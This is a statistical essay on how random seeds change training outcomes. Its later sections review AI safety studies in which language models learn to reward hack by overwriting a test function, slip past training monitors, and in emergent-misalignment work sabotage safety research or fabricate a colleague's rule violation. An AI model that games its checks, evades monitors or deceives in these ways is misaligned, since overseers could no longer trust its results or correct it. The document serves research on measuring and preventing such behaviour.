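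The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile shows how far apart the runs' scores are but is a poor measure of how many failed. In a large sample of runs that score either 0 or 900, this range is 900 whether 10% or 90% of them fail, but zero if only 4% fail. A reader who cares about rare failures would need a wider range or, better, a count of failed runs.

Tanaka and Mahmood concede that they have no theoretical reason for choosing 90%, and that the method depends on having enough runs. They consider it less suitable for language models, where one run can be very expensive, but still prefer it to the standard deviation with as few as five runs. With five runs, though, the 5th percentile is little more than the worst score in the sample. The chance that at least one run comes from the true bottom 5% is only 23% with five runs and 40% with ten.

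Tolerance intervals deal with this problem by widening the range when there are few runs. Patterson and colleagues define one by two numbers, the share β of future runs that it should contain and the acceptable chance α that it contains fewer. The widest version that makes no assumption about the distribution goes from the worst observed run to the best. With n runs, the chance that it contains at least a share β of all future runs is at least

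1 − nβ^(n−1) + (n − 1)β^n

A tolerance interval from the lowest to the highest result needs 46 runs to cover at least 90% of future runs with 95% confidence. With ten runs, it covers only about 61% at the same confidence. Tanaka and Mahmood accept that tolerance intervals are rigorous but find them harder to interpret than a plain range. Their objection is fair for a figure meant for quick comparison, but the wider tolerance interval is better for judging the risk of the next run because it reflects the uncertainty of a small sample.

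Learning curves can mislead too. They usually show the average of all runs at each time step, with a shaded band around it. If the seven successful runs each jump from 0 to 900 at a different time, the average rises in steps of 90, and a reader may mistake this for steady learning that no run showed. Tanaka and Mahmood instead draw every run's curve faintly and highlight the runs whose overall performance is at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. Patterson and colleagues likewise plotted the median agent among 50 DQN runs on Mountain Car, and its curve fluctuated far more than the average did. Ten runs are few enough to show every curve clearly, so highlighting is optional.

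### The success rate as a proportion

Once a rule defines which runs count as failures, the success rate can be reported with a confidence interval. For seven successes in ten runs, the exact 95% interval is 35% to 93%. The lower limit is the success rate at which seven or more successes in ten would happen 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which seven or fewer would. The failure rate could therefore be as low as 7% or as high as 65%.

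A common shortcut, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives 42% to 98%. It becomes useless when every run succeeds, because the estimated standard error is then zero. An exact bound still works in that case. If all n runs succeed, the highest failure rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n):

| Successful runs, with no failures | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
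|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

Language-model papers often report three runs, but even if all three succeed, the true failure rate could still be above 50%. The 3/n shortcut for the upper bound on the failure rate works for large samples, but for three runs it gives 100%.

If the failure rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − f)^n. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure therefore takes 9 runs when f is 30%, 29 runs when it is 10% and 299 runs when it is 1%. A single failure might look like an accident, so it can be useful to see at least two. At a failure rate of 30%, a 95% chance of that takes 14 runs.

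Classifying scores as successes or failures loses little useful information when a wide gap separates the two groups. It loses more when scores are spread across the range, as in Dash's grid experiment, where a plot of all 20 agents would be more informative than a failure rate.

### How many seeds a comparison needs

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) explain in *How Many Random Seeds?* how to choose the number of seeds for comparing two algorithms. The choice depends on the smallest difference worth detecting, the acceptable rate of false alarms and the acceptable chance of missing a real difference. They cover the t-test and the bootstrap, and warn that actual error rates can differ from the intended ones when the data violate a test's assumptions. Bimodal scores violate the t-test's assumption of a normal distribution, so comparing success rates is safer.

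For two success rates p₁ and p₂ with average p̄, the approximate number of runs of each configuration is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Distinguishing 60% from 75% takes 152 runs of each configuration, or 304 in total, with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| Success rates to tell apart | Runs of each configuration |
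|---|---|
| 70% and 95% | 36 |
| 70% and 90% | 62 |
| 60% and 75% | 152 |
| 70% and 80% | 294 |
| 65% and 70% | 1,377 |

Fisher's exact test is more conservative and needs about 165 runs of each algorithm for the 60% and 75% case. These numbers fit the broad conclusion of *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking, that identifying the best algorithm on a task can take hundreds to thousands of seeds per algorithm. The paper recommends experiments that investigate how an algorithm behaves rather than experiments that only rank it.

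Some questions take far fewer runs to answer if successful and failed runs are analyzed separately. Suppose a change leaves the success rate at 70% but raises the typical successful score from 900 to 950, with a standard deviation of 50 among successes. Comparing only the successful runs takes about 17 successes from each configuration, which requires roughly 25 runs of each. Comparing the overall means takes about 2,300 runs of each, because the gap between successful and failed scores is much larger than the improvement.

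The average score among successful runs can be misleading unless it is interpreted alongside the success rate. If a change makes the three failed runs succeed with scores of 600, that average falls from 900 to 810, even though no run got worse.

Pairing runs can also reduce the number of seeds needed. Patterson and colleagues recommend separate random number generators for the agent and the environment, so that two algorithms can start from the same positions under the same seed. The comparison then uses the difference within each pair, which has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), where σ is the standard deviation between runs and ρ is the correlation within pairs. A correlation of 0.5 halves the number of runs needed. But the correlation was close to zero in Bjorck and colleagues' paired runs, so pairing on initial weights and first experience would hardly have reduced the number of runs needed.

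### Tests for two peaks

The bimodality coefficient is a popular statistic for deciding whether runs form two groups. Its basic form is (skewness² + 1) / kurtosis, and researchers usually take a value above 0.555 as a sign of two peaks. A major drawback, according to *Good things peak in pairs*, is that nobody can derive the coefficient's probability distribution, so it doesn't support a proper significance test. It is also sensitive to skew. Any sample with just two distinct values scores the maximum of 1, so nine runs at 900 and one at 0 score as high as an even split.

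Hartigan's dip test is a proper significance test, but it can miss real groups. *Analyzing the fine structure of distributions* tried it on two equal bell curves with 15,500 points in each. The result became reliably significant only when the means were about 2.4 standard deviations apart, somewhat past the point where a second peak appears. Successful and failed runs are often much farther apart than that, so the main difficulty is having too few runs. For Sahu and Pandey's agent, the p-value was 0.38 with five runs and 0.07 with ten.

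A non-significant result from five or ten runs is therefore very little evidence for a single peak. *Good things peak in pairs* recommends using both measures and looking at the distribution. With ten runs, readers will usually learn more from a list of the ten scores than from either test.

### Single runs and the sign of a gain

If outcomes vary this much, comparing a single run of each method can easily favor the worse one. In July 2026, Sahu and Pandey estimated how often this would happen in research on computer-use agents. They took a published gain of 7.7 percentage points on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, and combined it with the standard deviation between runs on their own hardest tasks, about 0.3. A single-run comparison would then favor the worse method 33% to 44% of the time. For a gain of 20 points, it would do so 25% to 34% of the time.

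The lower and upper figures come from two ways of modeling the scores, one of which assumes a normal distribution. Under that assumption, if single runs have a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.3, or about 0.42. A true gain of 0.077 is only 0.18 standard deviations, so the worse method will score higher in 43% of single-run comparisons. Averaging five runs of each method lowers this error rate to 34%, and averaging ten lowers it to 28%. Lowering it to 5% would take about 83 runs of each.

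Sahu and Pandey could not rerun the AndroidWorld experiments, and they borrowed the variation from a different agent and different tasks. Their result depends almost entirely on that variation, so it doesn't show that a third of published gains are wrong. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which trained models to write code with reinforcement learning, the final scores of 32-billion-parameter models had a standard deviation of about half a percentage point across three seeds. With variation that small, a gain of 7.7 points would almost never change sign.

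Besides wrongly declaring the click impossible to teach, Sahu and Pandey found a trend in a single-seed experiment that disappeared when they repeated it with three seeds. With one seed, success rose steadily from 0.47 to 0.82 as they increased the number of training examples from 4 to 16. The three-seed averages were 0.44, 0.25 and 0.40. They also calculated that they would need about 46 seeds per task to separate two tasks with average scores of 0.53 and 0.71, so they declined to rank them.

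### Noise from evaluation

Language-model papers often report an average over several seeds that affected only the evaluation. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine finished models 20 times each on three sets of math problems. Although the models' weights were fixed, random sampling of the answers produced standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. The variation was largest on small tests such as AIME'24, which has only 30 problems, so a single answer moves the score by 3.3 points. Running one model on a different computing cluster changed its score by up to 8%.

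Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten evaluations, and found that several published gains from reinforcement learning fell within the evaluation noise of the starting model. However, averaging ten evaluations of one trained model gives a precise score only for that model, and no information about how another training seed would have turned out.

The two sources of noise add up. If each run's score is the average of K evaluations, the variance between scores is

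variance between runs + (variance between evaluations / K)

Evaluation noise can also hide a split. If two groups of runs have true scores 10 points apart, and repeated evaluations of the same model have a standard deviation of 8 points, then evaluating each run once merges the groups into one broad peak. Averaging ten evaluations per run reduces the noise to about 2.5 points, and the gap becomes visible. Evaluation isn't always noisy, though. Sahu and Pandey got the same results when they re-evaluated the same trained models, so all the variation in their scores came from earlier steps.

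### Runs too expensive to repeat

A laboratory that spends months of computing time on one training run cannot do ten of them, let alone 152. Patterson and colleagues answer this objection with an analogy from animal research. They argue that a lab that can afford only one rat should do different research within its budget instead of running a rat study with one rat.

That answer is right for claims that one method is better than another, but too strict for other claims. Patterson and colleagues themselves distinguish scientific studies from demonstrations, which show that something is possible. One successful run is enough for a demonstration, but it is very weak evidence of reliability, since one success in one attempt is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as low as 5%. The researchers can publish the result as long as they don't describe the method as reliable or attribute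 a small gain to it.

Repeating some fairly large runs is also more feasible than the objection suggests. *Correctness vs Efficiency* repeated three versions of its training with three seeds each, at both 7 and 32 billion parameters. The standard deviations were at most about one percentage point, so none of these 18 runs can have collapsed while the others of the same version and size succeeded. If all 18 had the same chance of failure, that chance is probably below about 15%. Three successful seeds of a single version would only have shown that it was probably below about 63%.

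Such agreement isn't guaranteed at that size. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model, without reinforcement learning, on three seeds. The variation between seeds was larger than the effect of any change it tested to the data or training recipe. On the same three seeds, however, the language of the model's reasoning did not vary, and the reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words long. Whether three seeds are enough therefore depends on what the researchers measure.

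When even three full runs are impractical, repeating a smaller version at least shows whether the method's outcomes tend to split into successes and failures. The failure rate may differ at full scale, because it can change with the step size, the model and the difficulty of the task. Restarting several times from a late checkpoint takes even less compute, but it misses any failure that happens before the checkpoint. For the largest runs, the failure rate will often remain unknown, and a paper can report it as unknown.

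### A reporting procedure

Before training, researchers should write down the number of runs, the seeds, the training budget and the rule for counting a run as failed. This rule can change the reported failure rate even when the groups look obvious. Sahu and Pandey put the chance of failure at about 30% for ten runs, matching the three that scored below 0.10, but their two-group fit assigned 40% of the same runs to the lower group. If no natural cutoff exists in advance, researchers can choose one afterward, say that they did, and show how the failure rate changes with other cutoffs.

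Choosing the number of runs in advance prevents a subtler bias. After seeing a promising difference on a copy of LinkedIn, Sahu and Pandey ran more test attempts there, partly to reach statistical significance. They ended with 8 successes in 20 attempts against 0 in 15. They disclosed the extra attempts, but their p-value of 0.006 overstates the evidence somewhat because it was calculated as if the sample size had been fixed. Adding seeds only to configurations that start well has the same effect.

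The paper should show every run, as a dot on a plot or a row in a table, along with its learning curve. Agarwal and colleagues urge researchers to publish individual scores so that others can analyze them later, and they released their own. Alongside the scores, the paper should report the success rate with its exact confidence interval, and the typical score and range among the successful runs. It can include a mean for comparison with earlier work, as long as the mean isn't the only number reported.

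Discarded runs need an explanation. Patterson and colleagues warn against dropping a run that diverged or replacing it with a new seed, since divergence may be how the algorithm fails. If the researchers in the ten-run example replaced each failure until they had ten completed runs, they would need about 14 attempts on average and could then report that every run succeeded. Researchers can exclude crashes caused by a broken machine if they report how many runs they excluded and why.

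Reporting only the best seeds can make almost any method look reliable. A method that fails 80% of the time still has a 74% chance of producing at least five successes in 30 runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* criticized papers that reported only the best few of several trials. Patterson and colleagues tried to reproduce the original results for SAC on a simulated running robot, and their 30 runs had a lower average and a wider spread than the published five. Adding an initial period of random actions, which the SAC paper had not mentioned, brought the average up to the published level. Keeping only the best five of the 30 seeds also brought the spread closer to the published one. This does not prove that the original researchers selected seeds, since five runs will normally have a narrower range than 30.

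The choice of checkpoint can inflate results in the same way. Agarwal and colleagues found that the algorithm CURL seemed better than the older DER partly because CURL's evaluation took the maximum of several scores. When evaluated the same way, DER scored far higher than CURL. In Mao and colleagues' coin-flip experiments, reporting each run's best checkpoint instead of its last would raise the share of runs with at least 50% accuracy from 16% to 36%. Choosing a checkpoint is legitimate if researchers fix the rule in advance and apply it to data separate from the final test.

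A complete report for the ten runs in the example could be this short: "We trained seeds 0 to 9 and discarded none. We counted a run as failed if its average score over the last three checkpoints was below 450, a rule we set before training. Seven of ten runs succeeded (95% interval 35% to 93%), and each scored 900. The other three scored 0."

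## Safety experiments in which the seed changed the outcome

Safety researchers often measure unwanted behavior, so the runs with the highest reward may be the bad ones. The usual example is reward hacking, in which a model earns reward through a flaw in the scoring without doing the intended task. In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) built a benchmark in which a small language model learns to reward hack, then tested several ways to prevent it, using three seeds for each.

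### A test function that the model can overwrite

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with GRPO on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. The environment checks each answer by calling a function named run_tests(). The prompt mentions this function in passing but doesn't say that an answer can define its own run_tests(), which then replaces the real tests. Wrong code with a run_tests() that does nothing therefore earns the full 3.5 points, the same as a correct answer. Without this hack, a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.5.

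An answer counts as a hack if it passes the model's own tests but fails the real ones, and a run counts as hacked if hacks outnumber correct answers at some training step. For the final evaluation, the team varied the function's name across prompts, so a model that had only memorized the name "run_tests" would not have counted as hacking.

Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09% of its answers. In every unprotected run, it still found the flaw after about 80 to 100 of the 200 steps. In the final evaluation, the trained models hacked 79% of the time, and in another 14% of cases they solved the problem but also overwrote the tests.

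The waiting-time formula explains why every unprotected run found the flaw. Each step used 256 answers, 16 to each of 16 problems, so even the untrained model, at a rate of 0.0009 per answer, would produce about 0.23 hacks or attempts per step. The chance of at least one is 90% within ten steps and 99% within 20, and the chance of none in 80 steps is about one in 100 million. Some attempts would have failed and earned no extra reward, but even if only one in ten worked, 99% of runs would have had a success within 200 steps.

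On these figures, a run makes its first attempt after about four steps on average, so most of the 80 to 100 steps must go to making a rare behavior common. As in the earlier toy calculation, such a series of small gains would also make runs take off at similar times. At the starting rate, a run would produce about 18 to 23 hacks or attempts in those 80 to 100 steps. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' small models needed about 35 winning groups, which is the same order of magnitude, although the two setups have little else in common.

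### Protected runs either stayed clean or broke out

Most of the protective measures relied on a monitor, a program that flags suspected hacks during training. The penalty takes 3 points off a flagged answer, while screening leaves the answer out of the update. The team tried both measures with five monitors: the correct labels, two versions of those labels with 10% and 30% flipped at random, a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity), and a second language model acting as a judge.

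The table counts the runs that ended with more than 20% hacking.

| Monitor | Penalty | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Labels with 10% or 30% flipped | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Probe | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Judge | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Total | 1 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

(The single screening breakout with flipped labels is an inference: *Steering RL Training* gives a total of four, of which the judge and the probe account for three.)

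In most runs, hacking either stayed near zero or rose to between 40% and 60%. The three runs that used the penalty with 10% of labels flipped averaged 15% hacking, but only one of them hacked. If the other two stayed near zero, that run hacked about 45% of the time. No run would then have been near 15%, so the average is not evidence that the penalty partly protected each run.

The team concluded that penalties prevent hacking better than screening does. Hacking broke out in 4 of 15 runs with screening and 1 of 15 with penalties, which alone is weak support for this conclusion (p = 0.33, Fisher's exact test). Three clean runs are also too few to show that any single measure is safe.

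Chance can matter even when every seed has the same incentives, as in the run that hacked despite the penalty. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, a hack earns an average of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 points. An honest attempt is mistakenly penalized 10% of the time, so if the model solves the problem with probability s, the attempt earns an average of 0.2 + 3s. Honest attempts earn more than hacks only if s is above 20%, which is roughly the untrained model's average on the training problems. Because the two average rewards are so close, a few unpunished hacks early on may be enough to push a run toward hacking. In the run that failed, the monitor missed a few hacks around step 50, and by step 100 about a fifth of all answers were hacks. Raising the penalty to 4 points would lower a hack's average reward to −0.1, which the team expected to prevent this kind of failure.

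Screening can also fail by discarding too many answers. In one run with the probe, the screen eventually discarded more than half of them, so each hack that got through had more weight in the update. This fits the earlier suggestion that small batches make seeds diverge.

### A prompt that permits the hack

The benchmark also included inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt permits or even requests the hack and the researchers remove that text before testing. They hope the model will associate the hack with the prompt and behave normally without it. Hacking during training is therefore expected, and the measure of success is how little remains in testing.

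The results varied widely between runs. Once the prompt was removed, models from some runs hacked little, while models from others had learned the hack almost completely. One of the prompts told the model only that its sole objective was to pass the tests. In one run with that prompt, the model never hacked during training, so there was no hacking to inoculate against. The most protective prompt added a description of the exact loophole, and it also reduced coding performance the most.

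Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) got a much cleaner result in *Countdown-Code*. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B exploited a similar flaw almost 100% of the time when the prompt described it, and almost never after the researchers removed the description. Their models were larger and their task was different, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered. I would not take either result as typical of the method.

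### Three seeds, then ten

A follow-up, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), used ten seeds per condition and trained for 400 steps instead of 200. The seed mainly changed the order of the problems. All ten unprotected runs hacked, as expected.

Screening with correct labels, which had looked safe, failed in four of the ten runs. The screen removed every full hack but kept answers that solved the problem and also overwrote the tests. Those answers received full reward, so overwriting could become more common.

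If the true failure rate is 40%, three runs in a row will be clean 22% of the time, so the original result may have been luck. The longer training may also have mattered. Hacking had already begun to rise in the earlier screening runs, reaching an average of 0.9%, and it might have risen sharply in some of them with another 200 steps.

### Whether a behavior appears, and when

Let F(t) be the share of runs in which a behavior has appeared by step t. If F(t) eventually reaches 100%, the seed affects only when the behavior appears. If it levels off below that, the seed affects whether the behavior appears. If an experiment stops while F(t) is still rising, runs in which the behavior would have appeared later will look the same as runs in which it would never have appeared.

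If only the timing varies across seeds, a clean run stopped early enough and will not stay clean with more training. If F(t) has leveled off, a clean run will probably stay clean under the same training, but a run with a new seed may not be clean.

Wong and colleagues have the best evidence that the seed can change whether hacking appears. They replaced many of the hard problems with easier ones, which raised the untrained model's success rate from 20% to 49%. Only six of ten unprotected runs then hacked, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. They continued all ten runs from 400 to 800 steps, and each run's hacking rate barely changed. If clean runs were equally likely to start hacking at any step, at a rate that would have 60% of runs hacking by step 400, there would be about a 3% chance that none of the four clean runs started by step 800.

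That is fairly strong evidence against a constant rate, but there are two problems. Training used a schedule that shrinks the learning rate toward zero by the end. If the extra steps continued at that near-zero learning rate, the model could hardly have changed, which would be enough to keep a clean run clean. The definition of a hacked run is also stricter on easy problems, because hacks must outnumber correct answers, which are more common there. A run with 30% hacks could count as hacked on the hard set and clean on the easy one. Even without these problems, the difference between ten out of ten and six out of ten gives only p = 0.09, though runs with monitors showed the same trend.

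The way GRPO computes advantages may explain the difference. If k of the 16 answers to a problem earn full reward and the rest earn only the format reward, each successful answer has an advantage of √((16 − k)/k). A hack that is the only success in its group has an advantage of 3.9, while a hack alongside seven correct answers has an advantage of 1, as do the correct answers. Each hack therefore gets a smaller advantage as the model improves at the real task. In some runs, honest solving may become dominant before hacking is common, which would be early commitment with a good result.

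### Rare hacks take longer

In other experiments, the seed mostly affected timing. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a hidden reward whenever a story contained a chosen word. Training ran for 100 steps, with 128 answers per step.

| Rewarded word | Stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
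|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

At its initial rate of 0.16%, "Tuesday" would appear about 0.2 times per step, close to the 0.23 for overwritten tests. It also took about 100 steps to become common. A researcher who stopped at step 50 might have concluded that the model had learned "copper" and could not learn "Tuesday".

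Prime Intellect concludes that rarity slows a hack without making it impossible, and that no level of rarity is safe. The data support this only for hacks that the untrained model occasionally produces. A word that appeared in one story in ten million would have about a 0.1% chance of appearing in a run of 12,800 stories. All six starting rates match whole numbers of stories out of 640. If they were measured on 640 stories, "Tuesday" appeared in only one, and its true rate could be several times higher or much lower. Without repeated seeds, the table also can't show how much the timing varies for a given word.

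Models don't always learn to hack a flawed reward within a practical amount of training. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen models trained on about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. The researchers suspect that Qwen 3 models don't readily transfer a tendency to hack from one problem to another. In *Steering RL Training*, the same trick worked on every problem, so each success could make the model more likely to use it on all the others.

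### Predicting the start of hacking

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) measured the variation in timing on a much larger scale. They collected 325 runs, most of them on the same overwriting flaw, with Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. They define the onset of hacking as the first step where at least half of the answers are hacks. Their definition of a hack is broader, since it includes failed attempts and correct answers that come with harmful tests.

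SimHack is a simulator that forecasts the onset of hacking without training the larger model. For each problem, it stores the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else. At each simulated step, it samples answers from those probabilities, then updates the probabilities for every problem based on which answers earned more reward than others to the same problem. Deng and colleagues fitted the update rule to ten runs of the smaller model, then simulated 100 runs of the larger model for each of eight training recipes. A recipe fixes the problem order, the learning rate and the number of answers per problem.

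They also trained the larger model ten times on each recipe. When they used five of a recipe's runs to predict the median onset of the other five, the average error was 23.5%. If onsets follow a bell curve, an error that size implies a standard deviation of roughly 40% of the typical onset. Every run of a recipe had the same problems in the same order, so this variation came from the sampled answers and other randomness in training.

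The variation also depended on the recipe. The five-run error was 9% when the easiest problems came first and 45% when the problems most prone to hacking came last. Five runs per recipe were too few to rank the recipes reliably, since the rankings from two halves of the runs had a correlation of only 0.67.

SimHack's forecasts had an average error of 11.3% and a rank correlation of 0.85. Although the simulator was fitted to a smaller model, it outperformed five real runs of the actual recipe, partly because 100 simulated runs average out more noise than five real ones. Deng and colleagues then used the simulator to choose four problem orders, which delayed the median onset in real training by 96.6% compared with four ordinary orders.

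Wong and colleagues reduced hacking by removing hard problems, whereas putting easy problems first made hacking start earlier. The two changes differ because an easy-first order keeps the hard problems and concentrates them late in training, when there are few correct answers to compete with hacks.

SimHack is less useful for telling whether a run will hack at all. It assigns the last training step as the onset for runs that never reach the 50% mark, and the median then hides how many of these there are. If six of ten runs begin hacking at step 80 and four never do, the median onset is 80, the same as if all ten had begun then. For one recipe, with less than half the usual learning rate, both the simulator and the five real runs had an error of zero, presumably because nearly all of its runs reached the end without crossing the mark. Those runs might never hack, or they might start if trained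 for longer. Plotting F(t) for each recipe would show both how many runs hack during training and when they start.

### The same training score, different goals

In all these experiments, someone who reads the model's answers during training can see which runs have gone wrong. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) studies runs that look the same until the test changes. Goal misgeneralization means that an agent competently pursues a goal its designer did not intend, usually in situations that training did not cover. In an earlier experiment, an agent had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem, so it seemed to have learned the color rather than the shape.

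Ramanauskas and Şimşek simplified the maze to a 5×5 grid and trained 100 agents with PPO, changing only the seed, which set the initial weights and the training mazes. They tested every agent on the same 1,000 new mazes. They measured capability by the average number of steps to reach an object, which is about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one that moves at random. They measured preference by how often the agent reached one object before the other. About 20% of the time, an agent crosses an object it is ignoring, so reaching one object first 80% of the time counts as a full preference.

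With a red line and a yellow gem, most agents remained capable and strongly preferred the gem, while several had no preference, so there was one main group with exceptions. With a green line and a yellow gem, the same 100 agents divided much more evenly. Many preferred the line and others preferred the gem, and most agents in both groups were still capable. With a blue line, some agents lost much of their ability to navigate. The number of groups therefore depended on the test as well as on the seeds, and a researcher who tested only the red line would have missed most of the differences among the agents.

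The training reward would not have revealed this. Every agent trained long enough to converge on reaching the yellow line, and a policy that looks for yellow earns exactly as much as one that looks for lines. Longer training might not help, because once an agent reaches the line every time, the reward no longer favors either goal.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose that this happens because agents see an image as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow is strong in both red and green, so an agent can find the yellow line through either channel, and the seed affects which one it relies on. An agent that relies on red can't easily see a green line and goes for the gem. To test this, they trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds. Given a red line and a green line, these agents divided roughly evenly, but many had no strong preference, so even here the groups were not clearly separate.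 An agent's choice between the two lines explained 56% of the variance in its choice between the gem and the red line.

That leaves much unexplained, and another experiment fits the theory badly. The researchers trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. The line was visible only in the red channel, so they expected the agents not to split. But when the agents were offered a yellow line and a red gem, about half still went to the line and half to the gem.

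Some disagreements between seeds were much rarer. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found it by searching 11 tests for anything unusual, so an outlier was likely to turn up, but 1,000 mazes are enough to show that this agent's preference was real. If one seed in 512 behaves this way, an experiment would need more than 1,500 seeds for a 95% chance of including such an agent.

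## Reproducing safety results when outcomes vary by seed

A team that repeats a safety experiment with two or three new seeds can get a different answer even if nobody made a mistake. The risk is greatest for findings about what a model does outside its training task. Chance can affect both whether the model learns the trained behavior and how far that behavior then spreads. A series of reward hacking experiments published in 2025 and 2026 shows how hard it is to tell why two results differ.

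### Reward hacking and emergent misalignment

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, 2025) reported that models which learned to hack their coding environments also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious actors and reasoned about harmful goals. This is emergent misalignment, broad harmful behavior that appears after training on a narrow fault. The models learned about the hacks either from hints in the prompt or from synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on thousands of invented articles and blog posts. Of the remedies tested, inoculation prompting worked most reliably.

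The replications that followed do not include the number of training runs behind these findings. That number matters because one run can show that misalignment sometimes follows hacking, but not that it usually does. Other researchers had no access to Anthropic's models or training environments, so they could not rerun the experiment with new seeds.

Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) rebuilt it with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). They trained two Olmo 3 models (7 and 32 billion parameters) and two GPT-OSS models (20 and 120 billion) on hard programming problems with three loopholes. One loophole let an answer end the program with a success code before any test ran.

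The version with synthetic documents and no hints used two seeds per model. All four Olmo runs learned to hack, and none of the four GPT-OSS runs did. Misalignment in the Olmo models was inconsistent, and most of it came from a test called Frame Colleague. In this test, the model plays a trading assistant and learns that its program will expand if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules. It can then fabricate a violation. The table gives the share of trials in which the trained models behaved badly on this test. The last two rows come from a version, run by accident, that had both the documents and the hints.

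| Model | Training | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Documents | 65% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B | Documents | 25% | 15% |
| Olmo 7B | Documents and hints | 44% | 71% |
| Olmo 32B | Documents and hints | 16% | Not listed |

If each rate comes from 100 trials, as the whole percentages suggest, evaluation noise would produce a gap as large as that between 65% and 39% less than once in a thousand tries, so the two trained models really did differ. But the usual 95% interval for the average of those two runs is −113% to 217%, so they give almost no information about what a third seed would do.

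The choice of checkpoint may also explain part of the gap. For every run but one, Golechha and colleagues picked a checkpoint by hand, just after hacking peaked. This is much better than choosing by the misalignment rate, which would have selected for the result, but the two seeds may still have been at different stages of training when the team tested them. The stage could matter a good deal, because some runs in the project learned to hack, collapsed to almost no reward and then learned to hack again.

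### Hacking without misalignment, and misalignment again

Another team later trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a more varied set of hackable coding environments, without synthetic documents or a KL penalty. Both models learned to hack frequently, and some of this behavior carried over to new environments. But their scores on the misalignment tests from the Anthropic work stayed near zero, except on one test that Kimi K2.5 sometimes failed even before training. The team also tried to provoke misalignment by telling the models during training that hacking was evil, but this made no difference.

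Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, got a result closer to Anthropic's. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests that honest solutions could not pass. They used five runs per condition with hints in the prompt, and four per condition for models first trained on synthetic documents. Misalignment rose when a run began to hack, and did not rise in runs that never hacked. Models given inoculation prompts still hacked, but their misalignment scores were about the same as those of models that never learned to hack.

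Their own question was whether documents that describe hacking as acceptable could protect a model in advance. The documents seemed to make misalignment worse. Hackers given the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined misalignment measure, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those without them. Of the 126 ways to divide the nine scores into groups of four and five, only the observed one gives so large a difference, so p = 1/126, or about 0.008.

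Some of that difference existed before reinforcement learning began, because the documents alone raised the score on one test from about 0 to 0.9. On the other tests, hacking raised the average score by 0.134 in models given the documents and by only 0.033 in models that were not. The replication therefore supports emergent misalignment, but excluding that one test, the effect in the ordinary prompted setting was small.

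### What the data can separate

Most of these studies changed several things at once, and few had enough runs to isolate the effect of any one change, so the most interesting difference between two studies may not be why they disagree.

The model family seems to have affected whether hacking appeared in AISI's document-trained runs. Hacking appeared in all four Olmo runs and none of the four GPT-OSS runs (p = 0.03 by Fisher's exact test). However, the Olmo models started from versions without any chat training, while the GPT-OSS models had already been through OpenAI's full training process, so the cause could be that earlier training rather than the family. The evidence for any single GPT-OSS model is thin, since two runs without hacking are compatible with a hacking rate as high as 78%.

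Two teams trained GPT-OSS 120b, so their results can be compared. Golechha and colleagues saw little increase in its misalignment with hints alone, and a decrease with documents and hints together. The Kimi team found almost none with different environments and no hints. Their agreement is better evidence about the model than either result alone. But the model did become misaligned when the Kimi team trained it to imitate insecure code, so it isn't immune.

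The effect of model size is less clear. With synthetic documents, every listed Olmo 7B run scored higher on Frame Colleague than every Olmo 32B run. With hints alone, the 32B run scored higher, at 27% compared with 18% for the two listed 7B runs. The reversal could be a real interaction between size and training method, or it could be seed variation, since the hints-only experiment had one run per setting.

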